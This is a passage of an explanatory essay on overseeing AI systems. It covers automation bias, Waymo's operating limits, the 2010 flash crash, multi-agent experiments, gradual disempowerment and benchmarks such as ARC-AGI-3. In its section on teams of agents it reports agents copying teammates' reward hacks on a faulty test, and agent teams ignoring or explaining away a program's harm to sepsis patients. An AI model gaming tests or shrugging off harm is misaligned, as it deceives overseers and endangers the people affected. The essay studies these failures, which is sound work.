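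Simulated patients also answer questions more reliably than real patients, who may forget things, lie about how much they drink, or mention an important symptom only as they leave. A simulation starts after the patient has been examined and the findings written down, and it ends before anyone has to persuade the patient to take the medication. Published cases have a known answer, whereas many people in a real emergency department have nothing seriously wrong or leave without a firm diagnosis. The obvious next step is a trial in which doctors use the system with real patients and researchers count how many recover.

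### Checking work one could not have done

Hospitals would probably have a doctor approve each of the system's diagnoses. That doctor may be less accurate than the system, so it isn't obvious what the approval adds.

People can often check an answer they couldn't have found. Working out which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but most people can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. Likewise, a reader or a program can check a long formal proof one step at a time, no matter who found it.

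A diagnosis can't be checked step by step, because the same fever and rash may fit five diseases and the evidence only makes some of them more likely. A biopsy or an autopsy may give the answer, or it may never be known. A doctor can still check parts of the reasoning, such as whether the test results are real, whether the disease explains every symptom, and whether a simple test could rule out something more dangerous. These checks catch some errors, but a diagnosis can pass all of them and still be wrong.

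A weaker overseer can also help by watching for the system's known gaps. An amateur can't improve most of KataGo's moves but can see that it is about to lose a loop of stones. This works only if the overseer knows where to look, and experience with human colleagues can mislead. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked several leading models of the time to build a web page for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, then most often filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled to build the board but would have checked that people could practise on it. A reviewer who takes polished code as a sign of careful work would miss the impossible positions.

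Overruling a system that is usually right can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 diagnoses and gets 990 right. A doctor reviews them all, corrects seven of the ten errors, and wrongly objects to 5% of the correct diagnoses, or about 50. If the doctor always has the last word, about 53 diagnoses end up wrong, three that the doctor missed and 50 that the doctor introduced. The system alone would have made ten errors. If the same objections lead to another test instead, and the test is reliable, only three errors remain, after about 57 extra tests.

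*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who were better at the task than the AI seem to have been better at judging when to trust it. This is a problem for overseeing superhuman systems, because the person is by definition worse at the task.

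Doctors may also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

### Why attention fades

The opposite mistake is to accept bad advice, as the consultants in the 2023 experiment did when GPT-4 misled them about the company's brands. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but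 their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

This gets worse as systems improve, because people are bad at finding things that are rarely there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for a target among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and stopped looking sooner.

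People have reasons besides laziness to stop checking sooner. If a check takes five minutes and the system errs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches every error will spend about 83 hours for each one found. Few people can take as much care with the 900th check as with the first, and an employer who counts finished cases will reward those who take less. In Gans's model of hidden unreliability, users struggle to learn where the errors are, and a long run of correct answers slows their learning further.

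Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures. The screeners find something often enough to stay alert, and managers learn how much the screeners miss. A hospital could do the same with deliberately wrong diagnoses, provided it removed them before anyone treated a patient. It could also ask doctors to write down their own view before seeing the system's, which takes longer but keeps them thinking.

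### Limits, stages, reports and liability

Other industries often limit where a system may operate, as well as having a person watch it. Engineers call the permitted roads, speeds and weather for a driverless car its operational design domain. California sets part of this domain by permit. In November 2025 it let Waymo expand from parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The freeway ban narrowed the domain again, but Waymo kept operating on city streets, where the evidence for it is strongest.

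Limits on where a system operates work best when the system can easily detect them. A car can reliably distinguish a freeway from a street, so "no freeways" is easy to enforce. "No closed lanes" is harder to enforce, because a car that fails to detect a closed lane won't detect that it has broken the limit. Limits offer little protection against an attacker, who can create conditions that the system handles badly without breaking the limits, as the Go adversary did with legal moves.

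Language models could have limits too, such as a maximum task length. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic's Mythos model completes half of the software tasks that take a person 16 hours. Since GPT-4, leading models have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time. An employer who needs 80% reliability could therefore give Mythos tasks that take a person about three hours.

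Staged release loosens the limits on a system as evidence builds. Waymo first tests in a new city with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one. When Waymo announced four new cities in July 2026, only employees could ride at first. The early stage depends on the specialist's attention, which can lapse. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

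FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* reports that draft California rules for driverless trucks would require at least 500,000 test miles across the intended domain before driverless testing moves on to commercial use, and a million miles in total. By the same rule of 3/*n*, half a million miles without an injury would show only that injury crashes happen less than once every 167,000 miles. Waymo's figure for human drivers on city streets is about one every 265,000 miles. So even a test without injuries wouldn't prove that a truck was as safe as a human driver, and much of the evidence would have to come after release.

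That makes incident reporting essential. Since 2021, American regulators have required driverless car companies to report crashes, and for Waymo this includes any physical contact. Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months of these reports, most of which must have been minor, given how few of the company's crashes injure anyone. But a reporting rule built around collisions can leave out near misses, such as a car driving through a work zone without hitting anything, and near misses are the best early warning of a rare disaster. David Harkey, the president of the insurers' institute, praised Waymo's results but warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The problem is harder in medicine, where a wrong diagnosis that nobody discovers is never reported.

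Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms regulators haven't thought of. If it must pay for every injury its cars cause, it will fix a flaw whenever the repair costs less than the injuries. But it can be hard to tell who caused an injury. Baron describes a lawsuit by a cyclist who was badly hurt in San Francisco when a Waymo passenger opened a door into her path. She claims the car had stopped illegally beside a bicycle lane, and that its system for warning passengers didn't prevent the crash. The passenger, the software and the company's choice of stopping places may all have contributed.

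Liability also works better for ordinary harm than for rare failures that hurt many people at once. Insurers can cover thousands of independent crashes because the total varies little from year to year. They can't spread the risk in the same way if one flaw injures 500 people in an afternoon, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying them all. Liability can also fall on the wrong person. If a hospital makes a doctor legally responsible for approving diagnoses the doctor has no time or means to check, this gives the hospital someone to blame without making patients safer.

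## Can society lose control while each system stays controllable?

Operating limits, staged release and liability mostly deal with one system or one company's copies of it. They can miss dangers that arise when many systems, each working as its owner intended, react to one another. One example is the flash crash in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. The systems involved were narrow trading programs, not language models.

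*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account, written by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces its summary. The crash began with the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the money on offer to buy E-Minis had fallen by more than half since the morning.

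1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, probably bought the first batch. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44.
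3. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
4. At 2:45:13, with few other buyers left, the high-frequency programs began passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then recovered.
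6. Meanwhile, many firms' share-trading programs had paused themselves because prices were moving so sharply. Some sell orders found only placeholder bids, and a few shares changed hands for a penny. By about 3:00, most prices were back to normal.

The fund's program sold more contracts when trading volume rose, on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of people wanted to buy. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though there are no new buyers. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts in a similar earlier sale by the same fund company took more than five hours. The company had made that earlier sale partly by hand and partly with programs that also factored in price and time.

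Nothing in this account suggests that any program acted against its owner's instructions. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. The paper also records a dispute about how aggressively the fund's program sold, so how much the program contributed to the crash is less certain than the official account implies.

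The pauses are the most useful part of the story for AI safety. A single firm was sensible to pause its own program, but when many firms did so at once, buyers disappeared. The exchange's pause worked because it stopped everyone together. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, a remedy few other parts of an economy have.

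### Teams of agents

Agents built on language models might do better than trading programs, since they can read one another's messages and notice that something is going wrong. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked versions of Claude to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

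No program could meet both the treatment target and the cost limit. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. That alone would bring the average cost to (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much to favour treating patients over saving money.

The researchers gave the job to a single agent and to a team in which a manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model. For Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower as a team than alone. The drop was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the other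 four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of single agents would not have predicted these gaps.

Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they saw that it missed sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Whether anyone tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, so there must be other causes. Extra reviewers and a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

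Those agents all worked for the same employer. In an economy, agents would often work for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. In its 77 scenarios, spread across four settings, the users had to share something scarce.

In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Agents in larger groups also did less. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% in groups of 16.

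In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to move routine appointments so urgent patients were seen in time, then rebook the displaced patients. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded about 70% of the time and the coordinator 84%. The separate agents reached 95% after the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers such as relatives, and book before ending the call. Separate agents can therefore do better than a coordinator without such rules, but someone has to work out the right rules, and different rules helped in each setting.

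Agents can also learn from one another to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

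Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Early warnings worked better. In networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds later if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings. The choice of model mattered even more. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

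Even honest agents can interfere with one another if they all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete eight jobs if they spread their requests correctly across two services. They wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. This problem could be much larger in an economy where thousands of firms rely on one model.

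### From a simulated team to an economy

These experiments are good evidence that how a model behaves on its own doesn't predict how a group of copies will behave. They don't reliably indicate how often an economy would fail in the same ways, because Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately set two conflicting goals, and Vaid chose problems that nobody could pass honestly and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

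The simulations also leave out most of what people use to settle conflicts, such as prices, contracts and courts. If the researchers sharing a computing budget had bid their own money for it, the least urgent jobs might have dropped out without any discussion. Prices aren't a complete answer, since the flash crash happened in a market. But a single coordinator isn't realistic for a whole economy, because nobody could give it everyone's requests.

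In all these cases the group does its job badly, and somebody could notice and fix it. The experiments can't show what would happen to people's influence if groups of AI systems did their jobs well.

### Losing influence without disobedience

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

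Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but more because institutions can't run without them. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy's income, and consumer spending is about 70% of its output. Companies supply coffee because people want it and earn the money to buy it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators can't ignore everyone. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

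AI would then remove this need one task at a time, and each step would make sense to whoever took it. A company whose staff approve every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and an army that refuses to use AI may fall behind its enemies. The overall result could happen even if nobody wanted it. This is the best-supported part of the argument, since people already give agents more freedom as they get used to them.

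As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them. With lower wages, people have less say in what companies produce. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. These losses reinforce one another, because companies can use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but no longer steer society, and a worse one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. They think the worse outcome could end in human extinction.

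### If people remain necessary

This argument depends on AI eventually doing nearly all mental work better than people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If AI remains worse than people at significant parts of mental work, companies and governments will still need people, and the argument becomes much weaker.

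Society could still lose control even if AI trails people at some tasks, because people's influence depends partly on how many of them are needed. Imagine a country of 100 workers in which AI has left only five jobs. If anyone can do those jobs, 100 people compete for them and wages are low. If only five people can do them, those five can demand almost anything, but the other 95 have nothing to bargain with. Either way, some people are still necessary, but most have lost their influence. Oil states are a real example, since they have always needed some people to run the wells.

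Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model with the same pattern. Wages rise at first, while AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before AI takes over the last task. So rising wages would not prove that people's position was secure.

Gaps in AI's abilities protect people's influence if they leave work for a large part of the population. Millions of people could still strike if AI stayed bad at nursing, building and teaching, but only a few thousand lawyers could if its one weakness were checking unusual contracts. The Danish study that found no effect of chatbots on earnings suggests that most workers had not lost bargaining power at the time, but it covered much weaker systems than today's.

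### Objections and replies

People might notice what was happening and stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who acts alone is at a disadvantage. A country that keeps people in charge, for example, may become poorer and weaker than its rivals. Limits on AI would therefore need international agreement, and the more wealth they cost, the more people would try to get around them.

A government could also tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem, because people would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes.

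That is a serious worry, but the evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps institutions that people build while they still have influence can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway is only a partial test, though, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

People might instead live on shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge argues that owning wealth doesn't guarantee keeping power. English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They didn't starve, however, so their history is better evidence that shareholders could lose power than that they could starve.

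Obedient AI could also work for ordinary people by explaining complicated laws, warning them that they were losing influence, or negotiating for them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates of this kind. These delegates would help people organise while they still had votes and jobs to bargain with, but would be much less useful to people who had already lost both.

### Who gives the orders?

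Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone being in charge. But controllable AI could also give a few people power over everyone else, and the people who direct it may want to do harm.

A president who loses an election and wants to stay in office needs police to break up protests, officials to change the records and soldiers to guard the parliament. Any of them can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian governments depend on people to staff their security forces, and that AI could remove this check. A well-controlled AI official wouldn't take bribes, but it also wouldn't refuse an order on grounds of conscience. AI therefore becomes more useful to such a president as developers get better at making it obey.

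Developers could train systems to refuse illegal orders. Someone would still have to decide which orders were illegal, and a system that can refuse its owner is harder to correct if its judgment is bad. A law could instead require several independent institutions to approve certain uses, such as deploying armed robots inside the country. That would divide power without letting the system overrule people, but it would work only as long as nobody could ignore the law.

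Gaps in AI's abilities do more to help society keep control than to protect wages. If AI can do the jobs of 95 workers out of 100, the five who are still needed can't keep up the incomes of the rest. But a few thousand soldiers can protect a whole country by refusing to fire, as long as the president has no machines to send in their place.

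## Do the gaps fill in?

How long a gap in AI's abilities lasts depends on its cause, and some causes are much easier to remove than others.

### Why some tasks lag behind

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University argues that AI could keep improving and still do some important things badly. She suggests four causes of this unevenness, and One Useful Thing adds a fifth: language models don't permanently learn from the work they do. Each cause can be used to predict where AI should improve first.

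| Cause | Where AI should improve quickly | Where gaps should last |
|---|---|---|
| Software can grade some tasks but not others | Mathematics, programming | Business strategy, planning an event |
| Some context isn't written down | Editing a company's code | Running a university's finances |
| Models retain little from experience | Tasks a newcomer can do | Jobs that take people months to learn |
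| Some settings have adversaries | A scientist's own research | Military work, anything open to the public web |
| Some work is physical | Mixing and measuring powders by robot | Building and repairing laboratory equipment |

The prediction about grading has held up well. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% a few months later, though on a revised version, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. Planned Obsolescence, a forecasting blog, describes a mid-January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks that models could finish half the time by the end of the year. By early March, the forecast already looked too cautious.

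Open-ended research is much harder to grade, and progress there looks slower. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes an experiment that gave AI agents six days and $3,000 to produce a research paper. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments. The papers' review scores amounted to "reject" or "strong reject".

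Still, models improve at work that only people can grade, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Automatic grading is also not enough by itself, since a computer could easily have graded the rope puzzles that Claude failed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, argues that models can automate a field only if they also learned enough about it in training. Even then, somebody must think the work is worth paying for.

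Toner's example of unwritten context is a colleague who manages the research centre's finances. The colleague has to know which of the university's web portals to use, which guidance is out of date and who can approve an exception. None of this is intellectually hard, but nobody could paste it all into a prompt. Unwritten context may partly explain why output per person at Anthropic grew much faster in programming than in sales.

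General progress seems least likely to close the gap in adversarial settings, because attackers improve too. The Go program KataGo, for example, remained beatable after every attempt to defend it. Leading models have since become much better at finding flaws in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

Robots can already mix some new materials and measure their properties, but other physical work involves more improvisation. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another. One piece of his equipment had a takeaway container taped to it. Toner doubts that an AI without decades of such tinkering could match a senior scientist, even one who only gives advice by phone. Waymo's cars show that machines can become very good at a physical task, but only after years of work on that one task.

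### Do abilities rise together?

The five causes would matter less if any improvement to a model raised all its abilities at once. Test scores seem to suggest this. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two programming tests, and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

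Part of this agreement comes only from the passage of time. A 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model at almost anything, so any two tests will agree when the comparison includes both. They could disagree much more when it includes only recent models.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each of 179 models a single number for its ability. On tests with more than 40 scores, that number accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Claude models did better than their number predicted on a programming test and worse on a test with images, and Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

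Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. The second is uncorrelated with the first and captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If 20 tests had nothing in common, each component would capture about 5% of the variation. In Epoch's data, the first component captured about half. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an average of all the tests.

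The second component gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to video and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". It was barely distinguishable from chance, and the remaining components looked like noise. Epoch also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which probably makes the data look more regular than they are.

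Epoch offers two readings of the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all the tests, so a developer who improves it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. They work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

In the deep world, general progress closes gaps, including ones nobody knew about. In the contingent world, developers close them roughly in order of commercial value, and only while funding continues. A weakness that doesn't drive customers away could remain for years.

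Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give the contingent reading a mathematical form. They treat training as a fixed budget *B* of adjustments to the model. If *Wᵢ* is the part that goes to ability *i*, then

W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ = B

and whatever improves programming is unavailable for planning. They allow for an exception when two abilities share the same internal machinery, because training one then improves the other. How much abilities share is exactly what separates Epoch's two worlds, and the paper has no data to settle it. It does make testable predictions, for example that a bigger model with the same narrow training goal will stay uneven, and that adding training aimed at neglected abilities will revive them.

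Their definition of unevenness, though, measures how much the *gains* from training differ between abilities. A company that spent its whole budget on its model's worst ability would count as making very uneven progress, even though the model itself had become more even.

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that could not have been in their training data. If the scores still followed the general component, that would support the deep reading. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, and tests that top models fail attract more attention than tests they pass. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training one of two copies of a model heavily on a single skill, then testing both on skills with no obvious connection to it. If the deep reading is right, the trained copy would improve at those skills too.

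The evidence so far slightly favours the contingent reading. Epoch regards Claudiness as weak evidence for it, and the large sums that developers spend on specialised training tasks as somewhat stronger evidence. Claude later improved sharply at mathematics, so its old weakness wasn't permanent. But the scores don't show whether it improved because Anthropic worked on mathematics or because Claude got better in general.

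Even in a deep world, models could remain very uneven compared with people. Here is an imaginary case.

| | Mathematics | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 5 |
| Model B | 60 | 10 |
| Model C | 90 | 15 |
| Average person | 40 | 95 |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, and a single component accounts for all the variation between them. Yet Model C scores far above people in mathematics and far below them on puzzles, which makes it more uneven than Model A, which trails people at both. Epoch's component analysis included no human scores, so it can't show whether models are becoming more like people. The four-skill estimates from August 2026 did include people, and in them models were strongest on science questions and weaker on abstract puzzles.

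### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 test targets one of those weaknesses, the difficulty models have with unfamiliar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, but isn't told the rules or the goal. General knowledge is little help because the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

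The foundation scores each level by comparing the number of actions the model took, *a*, with the number a typical successful human player took, *h*:

level score = (h / a)²

A model that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 scores 1%. A model can score slightly more than 100% on a level by using fewer actions than the person, and later levels count for more in the overall score. A run normally stops when the model has used five times the human number of actions, and finishing a level at that limit still scores about (1/5)², or 4%. An overall score below 1% therefore means the model left most of the levels unfinished.

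According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of roughly ten testers finished each game, and usually five or more did. On the 25 public games, testers succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and 12 of the 14 people who tried one of the games failed. The published records don't support Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%.

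The best official scores on the hidden games rose quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard run | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recordings to examine why models from the spring did so badly. Most often, a model noticed what a key did without working out what it was useful for. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite having the wrong idea about what clicking did. It kept that idea in the second level and never recovered.

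Some of the trouble came from the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

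OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said general settings available to every customer are fair, but software made specially for the test is not.

Astra's two scores come from the same distinction. In the standard run, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapter uses OpenAI's own features for keeping hidden reasoning and condensing long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across reasoning-effort settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard run and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. The standard run cost $26,098 and the adapter run cost $18,817. Memory within a game evidently made a huge difference, but it wasn't the whole explanation, since Sol had similar features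 in OpenAI's experiment and did far worse.

In one run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But it cost much more than the human players did. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the hidden set, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

ARC Prize calls the result a step change but doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general system should be able to solve the games in the standard run. It had said at the launch that a top score wouldn't prove general intelligence, so its caution predates the result. But Semafor reports that Chollet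 also said at the launch that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards general intelligence, so sceptics can't fairly dismiss the result.

A more serious doubt is whether developers trained their models on similar games. The foundation suspects something similar happened with the coloured-square puzzles in the two earlier versions of the test. Google's Gemini 3 used the test's private code for colours, in which 3 means green, without being told it. The foundation made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible. Astra's other results also suggest the skill is only partly general. Buntz notes that Astra came third, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, on a broad index of intelligence from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

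### Learning a board game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well players handle a new game the first time they play it. In most jobs, though, people repeat similar work and get better at it. Epoch AI tests for this kind of improvement with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. The part Epoch uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported on 1 July that three leading models played the game up to 30 times each, with the rulebook and a place to keep notes, and their scores stayed flat. An experienced human player had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

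The models were especially bad at avoiding damage. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so damage leaves the player with less time and fewer options. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and got about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play lost 3.5 cards a round. The models also wasted their practice by returning to the same few decks, even though choosing a good deck can double the achievable score.

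Epoch then gave the models a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With it, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more. This suggests that unwritten context may not be the only thing holding models back. Writing everything down won't help a company much if the model can't put the advice into practice.

By autumn, the results were very different. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best. The human baseline comes from the 13 people who completed the experiment, each with up to 60 paid hours to play. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had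 also used. Epoch has since banned the card because it let players skip much of the strategy the test was meant to measure.

To test whether a model learns from practice, Epoch compares its best result in two games after eight practice games with its best result in two games without practice. A high score alone doesn't show learning, since the model might have played well from the start. In July, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setup, and other leading models had gained two or three.

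The gap in learning from experience is therefore narrowing, even though the model's weights stay the same throughout. The model keeps everything it learns in its notes, so it would lose all of it if somebody deleted them. But a company could copy one agent's notes to a thousand others, which it can't do with an employee's experience. An outside auditor thought Epoch's setup probably understated what models could learn, because it restricted how they kept and organised information.

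### One weakness at a time

The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that a single technical or social problem often stalled the growth of electrical systems. He called such a problem a "reverse salient", by analogy with part of a military front that has fallen behind the rest. One Useful Thing applies the term to the weaknesses that AI companies concentrate on, because fixing one can greatly improve a whole product.

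Poor memory held back Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Sol could already reason well enough to solve many more of the games, but it kept losing its earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning and summarising old moves nearly tripled its score without any change to its weights. A forecaster who extrapolated the scores from March to June would have expected almost no progress, but one who knew about the memory problem might have expected a jump.

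This makes gaps a poor basis for long-term plans. A model that fails at a job may score equally badly whether it lacks ten abilities or only one. But companies can concentrate only on weaknesses they can identify and measure. The reverse-salient account therefore predicts fast progress on obvious failures that annoy paying customers and slower progress on subtle ones, such as a research agent's poor choice of hypotheses.

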